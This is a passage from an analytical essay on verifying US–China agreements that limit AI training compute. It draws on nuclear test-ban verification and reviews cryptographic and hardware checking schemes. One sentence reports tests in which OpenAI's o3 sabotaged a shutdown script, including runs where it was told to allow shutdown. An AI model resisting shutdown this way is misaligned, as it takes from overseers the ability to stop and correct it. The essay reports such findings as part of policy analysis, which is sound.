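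China's public proposals leave open how much inspection it would accept. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a global action plan for AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg, who distrust the plan, summarize it as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. China could support all three without accepting inspections, such as a count of Huawei's chips.

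### When the trailing state gains

Inspection also gives the trailing state information about the leader. Daley considers an agreement without a cap, in which each state declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. He thinks a trailing state might welcome the warning. China would have particular reason to welcome it if American companies began to automate AI research, because a seven-month gap could then grow quickly. With notice, China could assign more of its chips to one project or raise the matter with Washington before the new system was ready.

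Revealing weakness can also reassure a rival. In the example based on Slantchev's model, a state known to be weak wins 40% of the time instead of 35%, because its enemy sees no need to mobilize. Lindsey adds that overestimating an opponent can lead to war, just as underestimating one can. The Soviet leaders who overruled their generals in 1986 had decided that such exposure was worth accepting.

Exposure could calm or encourage the United States, depending on why it is racing. Some Americans oppose a pause because they fear that China would overtake them. They could accept a slowdown more easily if inspectors confirmed a sevenfold American advantage in computing power. Others want a lasting lead, and would learn from the same finding that they could probably get one. Chinese leaders can't be sure which group will govern in Washington for the length of an agreement, so they would be taking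 a considerable risk.

### What the leader would give up

During the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put it at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union could learn so much about it without inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is partly why the United States usually asked for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. The United States probably also has less to lose than China from a count of AI chips, because American companies already publish much of what a count would show. It has more to lose from inspections of training runs, because the leading American developers keep their methods and weights secret while their Chinese competitors release many of theirs.

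| What inspectors examine | Main American loss | Main Chinese loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip factories | Size of classified stocks | True total, reliance on foreign memory, smuggled chips |
| Training runs | Unpublished methods | Evidence of copying, and some unpublished methods |
| Finished models | Weights of the strongest models | Little for models already released |

China would thus lose more from inspection under a cap on compute stocks, and the United States would lose more under a cap on training runs. Negotiators might try to trade one exposure for the other, but the two are hard to compare. China could use American training methods in every later model, whereas the United States would learn about supply problems that China might solve within a few years.

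Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep its lead and reject any deal. In their July 2026 article, they give two reasons why China favors AI arms control. First, they expect China to cheat, because American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Second, they think a country that is behind benefits when everyone else slows down. Instead of a deal, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud computing. They cite estimates that American control over such inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

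The argument about slowing down depends on the kind of cap. An equal ceiling on training runs would let China catch up while American companies waited. A freeze on compute stocks would preserve America's sevenfold advantage, so China would probably refuse it, as the Soviet Union had reason to refuse the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

Dodge and Hochberg overstate the difficulty of verification when they call it almost impossible against a hostile regime. Daley points out that a large training run can produce evidence before the model is finished. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is much stronger for small hidden sites and for model weights, which fit on a few disks.

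The main historical example is a failure of enforcement. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did nothing. More intrusive inspection would not have changed that. If Chinese law would do less than American law to stop cheating, monitors would have to watch China more closely, which would put more of its secrets at risk. That would make a deal harder to reach, but it doesn't show that monitors would miss the cheating.

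They are more convincing about what a state loses by complying. In their account, Cold War treaties kept the United States from learning about the restricted weapons, while a cheater could go on learning. This would matter even more for AI, where developers gain know-how by running experiments, so an American company that obeyed a cap would lose experience as well as time.

Denying China hardware has a real advantage over a treaty because it requires no American disclosure. But if a third of China's computing power is smuggled, a lot of hardware is still getting through, and denial does nothing about the danger that the leader loses control of its own systems. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that danger, citing tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They still conclude that the United States should go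 as fast as possible. A government that took those results more seriously would value its lead less, and might give up some know-how to get its rival to slow down too.

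## Reporting only that a threshold has been crossed

In a threshold report, a state discloses only whether it has crossed an agreed limit. This would let it show that it was under the limit while revealing fewer secrets. China, for example, could report that none of its training runs exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, or that its compute stock was below five million H100-equivalents, without disclosing the actual figures.

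Some domestic rules already use thresholds. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that these rules rely on developers' own figures and no regulator has an independent technical way to check them. A government may accept self-reported figures from companies it can search and fine, but it would want more evidence from a rival state.

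### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

How much a rival learns from a threshold report depends on what it already believes. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A report that the total was under five million would tell American analysts almost nothing. A report that it was under three million would rule out the top 60% of that range. Even that would reveal far less than an inventory, which would give the exact total, addresses and owners.

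Repeated answers reveal more than a single one. If a rival could choose a new limit each time, each answer could halve the range of possible totals. Five answers would narrow the three-million-chip range to about 94,000, and ten would narrow it to about 3,000. A treaty is unlikely to let a rival choose limits at will, but a limit that changes over time has a similar effect. Suppose states must report whether their stock exceeds a warning level that rises every year. A state that reports being over 2.5 million chips one year and under 3 million the next has revealed its total to within half a million, unless its stock changed in between.

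The date of a report can also reveal a quantity. Suppose a state must give notice on the day its computing since the start of the agreement passes 10²⁸ FLOP, and it does so on day 200. Its chips must have averaged 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 1.45 million H100s at the rate used earlier. The date alone reveals this average to within half a percent, even if the notice contains no figures. An annual report would have shown only that the average was equivalent to at least 790,000 H100s, but the warning would have come months later.

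Daley adds that a series of reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, publications and information about hiring. The parties could limit what the reports reveal by fixing both the threshold and the reporting dates in advance. But they would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, and each change would reveal whether the laboratory had crossed the new threshold.

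### An agreement to warn

Under Daley's agreement without a cap, the United States and China would give notice of their largest training runs. The agreement would forbid any run above a set size that was undeclared or unmonitored. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that would reveal any tampering. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare limited extracts from those records with chip inventories, and could request access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

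A reporting threshold requires less restraint than a cap, because each state may train a model of any size as long as it gives notice. A state also has less reason to cheat, since it can legally do a large run by declaring it, and hiding the run would gain it only surprise. Daley thinks such a deal is plausible if both states expect AI development to continue, neither thinks a small lead would last, and each considers an emergency response to a surprise worse than openness.

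But a warning agreement also achieves less. Because the race continues, the agreement saves less value, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, and so leaves less to reward compliance. If both that reward and the temptation to cheat were half what they are under a cap, the states would need the same chance of detecting cheating.

An agreement that restrains a state less can also expose it more. A state that obeys a cap has no large training runs to show anyone, whereas under Daley's agreement it would announce its most important runs before they began and admit monitors while they were under way, which would risk revealing its methods.

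### Ten truthful reports and one forbidden run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten data centers each do 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the same run, which would take about 58 days at sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each. Every operator declares all its chips and truthfully reports that its site stayed under the limit, but the run totals 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what the agreement allows.

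A lower limit for each site wouldn't help much. The limit per site would have to be about 10²⁵ to ensure that 96 sites, the number in one version of Epoch AI's list, could not jointly exceed 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips reaches 10²⁵ in three days, so much ordinary work would exceed the limit.

A developer could also split a run over time by stopping just below the limit, saving the weights and starting a "new" run from them. To prevent this, the agreement could count all the computation used to produce a model, including the computation used for earlier models it was built from. Monitors would then have to know which models were built from which, and a developer may want to keep that secret.

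The reports therefore have to cover jobs instead of sites, and someone has to connect the parts of each job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not carried out a run above a limit. The developer would account for every job in its data centers, show that none contributed to such a run, and show that the jobs added up to the data centers' full capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten state the general rule that monitoring must cover every combination of chips that could together exceed the threshold.

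This brings back the need for an inventory, because checking that the jobs add up to full capacity requires a count of the chips. The accounting must also leave very little computation unaccounted for, which Brundage calls "dark compute". To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, a state with a million H100-equivalents would have to account for at least 92% of their computation, and one with ten million for more than 99%.

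Cloud computing makes the accounting harder because a customer can divide a job among several companies, each of which sees only its own part. Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where operators cooperated. The accuracy falls when a job is spread across providers. Some providers may also be in other countries, and Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would need help from the states that host their chips.

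Even a perfect counter inside a chip would show only how much that chip had done, not which chips it had worked with. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari notes that the counters exist for debugging and that the chip's own control software can access them, so a state could probably tamper with them. A secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

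States could instead physically prevent large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small pods with connections too slow for the pods to train one model together. A pod of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so monitors would not have to examine its jobs. They would still have to find every pod and check its cables. The owner could no longer use a large site for one large permitted job. If training methods came to need less communication, states would have to lower the permitted connection speed.

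Either way, someone needs a list of all the large clusters. The state could keep the list from its rival only if it could cryptographically seal the entries and prove that they added up. The accounting covers only chips on the list, so finding undeclared sites would still require a separate search.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, banned underground weapon tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had to reveal the yield of its ordinary permitted tests.

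The choice of limit had little to do with what monitors could detect, according to van der Vink and Paine's article "The Politics of Verification" (1993). The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads, and some American tests were two to seven times the limit. An AI threshold with a delayed start could set off a similar rush to exceed it before it applied.

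The treaty also had to account for tests split into several explosions. Under its later protocol, explosions within a circle two kilometers across and within a tenth of a second of each other count as one test with a combined yield. A rule based on distance suits explosions but not AI, because data centers hundreds of kilometers apart can work on the same model.

#### Why checking a threshold required data

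The two countries planned to estimate yields from seismic waves, which stations around the world could record. American analysts calculated yield from the strength of the waves, using a formula fitted to American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is cold and transmits it well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looked larger than one of the same size in Nevada. Americans already knew the formula could be badly wrong, because it had given 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965.

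To judge whether a test exceeded 150 kilotons, each side therefore needed information about the other's rock and past tests. The original *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required them to exchange:

- the boundaries of every test site, outside which neither could test
- the density, porosity and water content of the rock, and how fast seismic waves traveled through it
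- the location of each test after it had taken place
- the exact yield, date, time, depth and location of two tests in each geologically distinct area, preferably close to the limit

The 1976 White House document *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* noted that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had given the other data on its weapons testing before.

The two countries were to exchange the data once both had ratified the treaty. The US Senate delayed its approval, partly because some senators doubted that analysts could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The data would have improved those measurements, but it stayed secret until the countries exchanged it in June 1988.

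#### The dispute over Soviet tests

In the meantime, the US Air Force's monitors estimated that several Soviet tests were well over the limit. In 1977 their scientific advisers agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 until 1990 the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

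Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a way for the Carter administration to avoid confronting Moscow. By its account, even with the correction, Soviet tests soon appeared to be about twice the limit again. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that the accusations came from not allowing properly for geology. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, reached a similar view in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Estimates for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests were above 150 kilotons, but so were estimates for about as many American tests when analysts used the same method. One would expect this if both countries were testing up to the limit and the measurements contained random errors.

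Officials described the seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a test at the 150-kiloton limit would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, though critics took the officials' figure to mean that the Soviet Union could safely test at that size. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would pass about one time in five, and three such tests would all pass less than 1% of the time. The more serious problem was that half of all permitted tests at exactly 150 kilotons would look like violations. A developer that trained right up to a FLOP limit would also risk appearing to violate it if its rival could only estimate the size of the run.

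#### The joint experiment and ratification

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole about ten meters from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable would indicate the yield. The administration expected this to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested the method together at each other's sites. At the American test in Nevada, the cable measurement gave about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported a Soviet seismic estimate of 140. American officials said the test had been within the limit. Both figures differed from the limit by much less than the cable method's margin of error, so even this more intrusive measurement could not show clearly whether a test so close to the limit had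 exceeded it.

The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this to the success of the joint experiments. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the long delay had more to do with disagreement in Washington about whether to limit testing at all. They report that some officials liked the cable method because it was useless for policing a complete ban and because negotiating over it would take up time. They also believe that properly calibrated seismic methods would have been about as accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed about the accuracy, but its study is not independent support because van der Vink directed it.

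#### What the final protocol exposed

The protocol that entered into force with the treaty required something very close to a threshold report. At least 200 days before a large test, a country had to say whether the planned yield exceeded 35 kilotons and whether it exceeded 50. The two answers placed the planned yield within a range. The notice also gave the date, location, depth and type of rock.

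If the other country then chose to use the cable, it was also entitled to a detailed map, a geological description and drawings of the outside of each canister holding a nuclear device. Its staff could take rock samples, measure the canister and watch the hosts lower it into the ground. The Office of Technology Assessment expected foreign staff to spend perhaps ten weeks at the site before each test. They needed this access because an error of one meter in the distance to the cable could change the estimate by 50 kilotons. They ended up with an estimate of the yield itself, which a threshold report is supposed to keep secret.

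A limit on training runs would probably require similar disclosures, though the comparison is rough.

| Disclosed to check the 150-kiloton limit | Likely counterpart for a limit on training runs |
|---|---|
| Boundaries of test sites | Addresses of data centers able to take part in large runs |
| Properties of the rock | Types of chip and how efficiently they work |
| Exact yields of two past tests in each area | Exact sizes of a few past runs on each kind of cluster |
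| Outside dimensions of the canister | Layout of the network between chips |

The same chips can do different amounts of work in the same time, depending on how efficiently they are used. If monitors knew how many chips had worked on a job and for how long, but not whether the chips had run at 35% or 45% of peak speed, their highest estimate of the operations performed would be about 1.3 times their lowest. The parties could avoid disclosing efficiency by limiting chip-hours multiplied by the manufacturer's rated speed, instead of the operations actually performed. An inefficient developer would then get less training out of the same allowance.

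The nuclear negotiators also limited what the cable revealed. The cable could pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that a detailed analysis of the pulse would expose the weapon's design and performance. The protocol therefore required an "anti-intrusiveness device" on each cable to cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. The host supplied the device from models both countries had approved, and only the host controlled it during the test. Afterwards the visitors made two identical copies of the data, and the host chose which one to keep.

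Engineers could separate the signals the device handled because a shock wave crushing a cable is quite different from an electromagnetic pulse. In a data center, however, the same traffic between chips may reveal both the size of a run and the methods behind it.

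## Checking computation without seeing its contents

A filter like the one that protected weapon designs during nuclear tests would be hard to build for a data center. States could instead let a computer examine everything and report to inspectors only whether the operator had stayed within the limit. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that, if nothing else leaked, states could reach a deal even when cheating was very tempting.

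### The nuclear forerunner

Disarmament researchers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. If two states agreed to dismantle warheads, each would want to know that the other was dismantling real ones. But a measurement good enough to show this would also reveal how the warheads were built.

One answer is an information barrier, a closed instrument that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to be sure the instrument isn't passing on the measurements, and the inspectors have to be sure the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make the equipment more complicated, so both kinds of assurance become harder to get.

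*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) further develops a proposal for a system that never measures the secret. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. In one illustration, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs to check that she was honest. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts those. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't tell how many came from the bags.

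With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A beam passes through the object and leaves tiny bubbles in detectors behind it. Suppose 1,200 bubbles would form in the detector at one spot with nothing in the way, and 700 with a genuine warhead there. Before the inspectors arrive, the owner exposes that detector until it holds 500 bubbles. A genuine warhead adds 700, so the inspectors count about 1,200 there, as they do at every other spot, and see a blank image.

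The owner could present a fake and prepare detectors to suit it. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead that they picked from a deployed missile, and decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object. The fake has a 50% chance of passing one round. After five rounds, the inspectors' confidence is 95% (Glaser, 2015).

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested this with aluminum and steel cubes. A matching object produced an image with only the expected noise. The detectors clearly showed a difference when the researchers swapped the cubes from left to right, or added or removed a steel one. The evidence was weaker when an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, since chance alone would produce a difference that large 1.3% of the time.

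Some materials are also hard to tell apart using fast neutrons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) warns that a well-chosen substitute could pass for weapon material. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies. They detected fakes made with the wrong mixture of metals in about five minutes per object. Their test objects contained molybdenum and tungsten in place of two kinds of plutonium. With a real warhead, technicians would have to remove the core before inspectors could use the method.

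*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrates a complete measuring chain with no digital logic or software, which leaves much less for either side to tamper with. It also cites related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. No treaty has yet used any of these methods.

AI verification can borrow a procedure from nuclear warhead verification, in which the owner prepares the evidence before the inspectors choose at random what to test. It doesn't need a genuine reference object, because a computer can repeat a declared calculation and compare the results. Because this check is itself a computation, it requires digital electronics, and the two states must find a machine they both trust, as they must with an information barrier.

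### One scheme from start to finish

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the states would build, maintain and guard together, and in which neither could read the other's data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that could supply it with evidence. Suppose an operator declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶. A scheme that combines the two proposals would work like this:

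1. The states agree on a register of the site's chips. Inspectors compare it with the racks and make sure that every cable leaving the cluster passes through an approved recorder.
2. During training, the operator divides the run into segments and keeps the code, settings, data and checkpoints for each. It sends the inspecting state a commitment to each segment's records.
3. The recorder makes its own commitments to all the data entering or leaving the cluster. It sends the inspecting state only those.
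4. Once the commitments have arrived, the states choose segments at random. Each commits to a secret number, both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines the choice, so neither state can steer it.
5. The operator sends the chosen records, encrypted, to the neutral data center. Computers there confirm that the records match the commitments, rerun each segment from its opening checkpoint, and see whether they reach the closing one. They also count the operations and compare the declared work with the recorded traffic.
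6. The data center reports a pass or a fail and erases the records.

A commitment is a cryptographic seal that hides data and makes later changes detectable. To make one, a computer combines the records with a random number and calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every character. If the operator later altered one character, the hash would no longer match. Without the random number, a rival could uncover a short secret, such as a chip count, by hashing every number up to ten million and looking for a match.

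The operator must not know in advance which segments the states will check, or it could keep honest records for those and invent the rest. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, add that checks are more reliable after training ends, because a cheater who sees checks during training might work out which parts the auditor tends to choose.

Rerunning a sample can take much less compute than the original run. If the operator splits the run into a million equal segments, each takes 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Rerunning 3,000 of them takes 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.3% of the original run. A thousand H100s could do this in about eight days.

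Storage is a bigger problem. A model with 500 billion weights takes up at least a terabyte at two bytes per weight, so saving a copy for every segment would require a million terabytes. Jin and colleagues' software, AFTUNE, saves fewer copies and recreates a missing one by rerunning the computation from the last saved copy. It also checks the model a few layers at a time, so the checking computer never has to hold the whole model.

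### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false, one random check misses the falsehood with probability 1 − f. All of n checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one segment in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment. The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of segments that are false, not on how much computing the state does.

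The relevant quantity for a cap is the share of a state's computing work that a forbidden run would take up. Suppose a state registers all its chips but hides one forbidden run by lying about what some of them did over a year. The numbers below are for the rate used earlier and segments of equal size.

| Registered H100-equivalents | Hidden run | False share of the year's work | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
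|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10 million | 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.79% | about 380 |
| 1 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.79% | about 380 |
| 10 million | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.079% | about 3,800 |

These numbers are small for a whole country, but the states must draw the sample from everything the chips did, including work for banks and hospitals, because a cheater would disguise the run as ordinary business. After 3,000 successful checks, inspectors can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the work was falsely reported. But in a state with ten million chips, 0.1% of a year's work is still enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

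Deterring cheating may take fewer checks than detecting it with near certainty. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, so the risk of a single failed check can deter it. In the earlier worked example, a 28% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when nothing leaked, and about 41 checks would provide that chance if the false share were 0.79%.

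The formula assumes that false segments always fail and honest ones always pass. But AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original. If inspectors tolerate small differences, a cheater can hide changes within the tolerance. When Jin and colleagues checked how finished models had processed requests, the errors with one common 16-bit number format were too large for the check to mean much. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller.

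If inspectors treat every failed check as a violation, they will sometimes accuse honest operators. If one honest segment in 10,000 fails by accident, 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya thinks operators can avoid most false alarms by recording the type of chip, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips and how many requests they processed together. A computer with that information can reproduce the original rounding exactly, as Cankaya has demonstrated on a model with four billion weights. Stray faults would remain, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so the states would need to agree on how to investigate failures.

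### Adding up sealed totals

Random checks test whether individual records are true. The states also need to know that the records add up to less than the limit, including when ten data centers work on the same run. If the records are sealed with Pedersen commitments, a type of cryptographic commitment, the states can add them up without opening the seals.

In a toy version, the operator seals a quantity m by picking a random number r, calculating 2ᵐ × 3ʳ, dividing by 23 and publishing the remainder. If one site used 3 million chip-hours (m = 3) and the operator picks r = 4, then 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 and the remainder is 4. If a second site used 2 million chip-hours (m = 2) and the operator picks r = 6, then 2² × 3⁶ = 2,916 and the remainder is 18.

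Anyone can multiply the two published numbers to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23. The seal on the total, 5 million chip-hours with r = 10, is also 3, because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The seals reveal nothing about either site's chip-hours. The first site's 4, for example, could equally be a seal on zero chip-hours with r = 3.

Suppose the limit is 7 million chip-hours and the sealed total is 5 million. The operator has to show that the unused allowance, 2 million, isn't negative. Anyone can calculate a seal on this allowance from the limit and the sealed total. The operator writes 2 in binary as 010 and seals each digit separately. It then proves, without opening the seals, that each one contains a 0 or a 1 and that together the digits represent the allowance. Three binary digits can't represent a negative number, so the total must be within the limit.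 Each site has to prove in the same way that its own entry isn't negative, or the state could cancel out a large run with a negative entry.

With numbers this small, a cheater could easily find a second quantity that fits the same seal, or exploit the way the remainders wrap around. Real systems use numbers far too large for either trick to be practical, and ordinary computers can still make and check the proofs quickly.

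This method would detect a run split across ten data centers that each truthfully reported 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their sealed entries would add up to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the operator could not produce a valid proof that the total was below 10²⁷. An operator could use the same method to show that its jobs accounted for all the chip-time at a site without disclosing the size of any job.

The proof covers only the arithmetic, so an operator could seal false numbers, or assign part of a forbidden run to a different project, and the sum would still be correct. The random checks have to catch this cheating, so verification requires both methods.

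### Comparing the main designs

Evidence for these checks could come from inside the chips, from a casing around them, or from the cables. The designs differ mainly in whose hardware each state would have to trust.

An attestation is a signed statement by a device identifying its hardware or software, or what it has run. Nvidia's H100 can already make one, using a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory. Ansari says this suits small jobs on single chips better than frontier training. Citing *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Ansari writes that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, but Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation.

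The more serious difficulty is that China would have to trust statements signed with an American company's keys, and the United States would have to trust statements signed with Huawei's. A series of attacks has also broken the protected areas in Intel's processors, which Ansari treats as a warning. Ansari does not estimate how much attestation would slow a large cluster. Jin and colleagues found that training a small image model entirely inside a protected area took 31 times as long as normal, which is why AFTUNE uses such areas only for checks.

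*Tamper-evident enclosures.* A separate guard processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed casing and watches all the instructions and data passing in and out. It could count operations, record which data and code the chip used, and help show that the chip did nothing else. If someone opened the casing, sensors would erase the device's keys or permanently disable it. It is still unclear how the guard would affect speed, and Ansari reports that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari thinks a casing that reliably shows signs of tampering would be good enough, as it is for nuclear inspectors, even if it can't keep a determined state out.

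Baker and colleagues describe recorders that would intercept the data chips exchange while working together. Analysts could compare this traffic with the declared job to look for undeclared work. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, and Cankaya mentions a German exchange that recorded its traffic with 60 devices. The cables between AI chips carry far more data, so recorders might have to take random samples. Engineers at Amodo are testing whether simple glass splitters can copy the signals at such speeds.

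The device that Cankaya and colleagues described in June 2026 sits where the cluster connects to the outside world, rather than between its chips. It overwrites unused parts of each data packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that an operator can't hide messages in the unused parts or the timing. It then hashes the contents to produce a fingerprint of the whole cluster's traffic. The operator keeps the original data in case the inspecting state asks for a check.

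The hashes travel to the inspecting state along an optical fiber, and a glass splitter gives the operator an identical copy. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Each state has to trust only the glass and other simple parts that both can examine, not the other's processors. The device shows whether the declared work accounts for everything that came out of the cluster. It can't directly show that no other work happened inside, and some results could still leave in a model's ordinary answers.

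Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. No one has yet tested the design in hardware. Their simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built related devices that work at that speed.

With *zero-knowledge proofs*, the operator's own computers would prove mathematically that a calculation was correct, and the inspecting state would never need to process the secret data. However, these proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The chip could do the calculation in about 0.4 seconds, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long. At that ratio, a million H100s that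 could finish the run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under three days would need about 14 years to prove all of it.

Sampling keeps the computation needed for proofs manageable. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests had broken the rules. But this estimate covers only the use of a finished model. For language model training, Jin and colleagues cite proofs only for a method that adjusts a small part of a model. Proof systems also work with whole numbers and don't reproduce the rounding in AI chips. Most need the model's basic design to be public, which a leading developer may not accept.

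AFTUNE provides the best measurements of a working system. Keeping its records slowed the training of two language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, by 11% to 36%, and larger blocks reduced the delay. At the lowest setting, the 14-billion-weight model needed about 87 megabytes of storage per training example, or 87 terabytes for a million examples. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for customers who want to check a cloud company's work, and it relies on protected processors that a rival state might not trust.

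| Design | What it can show | What it needs | Measured overhead | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Which software a chip ran | Trust in the chip's maker | None for a large cluster | On sale, but untested as a treaty check |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Operations, data and code | A guard processor and casing | None | Several years for strong security |
| Recorders between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Taps on very fast cables | None | Similar products exist, but not for this use |
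| Whole-cluster fingerprints | Whether declared work explains all traffic in and out | Control of every outside link | None in hardware | Published design |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a calculation was correct | A great deal of extra computing | Nearly 2,000 times the original work | Usable for samples of model use, not for frontier training |
| AFTUNE | That sampled parts of training were correct | Protected processors and a lot of storage | 11–36% on two language models | Working software for cloud customers |

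No design that rival states might accept has had its overhead measured at the scale of a frontier training run. The 11–36% figure is encouraging, but frontier training involves far more chips and data, and a hostile government would try harder to cheat than a cloud company would.

### How soon states could rely on these checks

Harack and colleagues combine the designs in two ways, both relying on the neutral data center. One uses the protected modes that leading AI chips already have. The other adds new recorders to the network and encloses the hardware so that no traffic can bypass the recorders. States could run both at once, so a hidden flaw in the chips would not defeat the whole system.

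They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after about five years of serious effort. New devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years to reach most of the world's hardware. They also say the cost and difficulty of the network approach at full scale are still unknown.

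Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- analog sensors, such as power meters, to check that the declared work adds up to the site's expected total
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues think that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent. The same guards would protect the taps and the sensors, so a state that corrupted the guards might defeat both. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until researchers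 make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to being ready.

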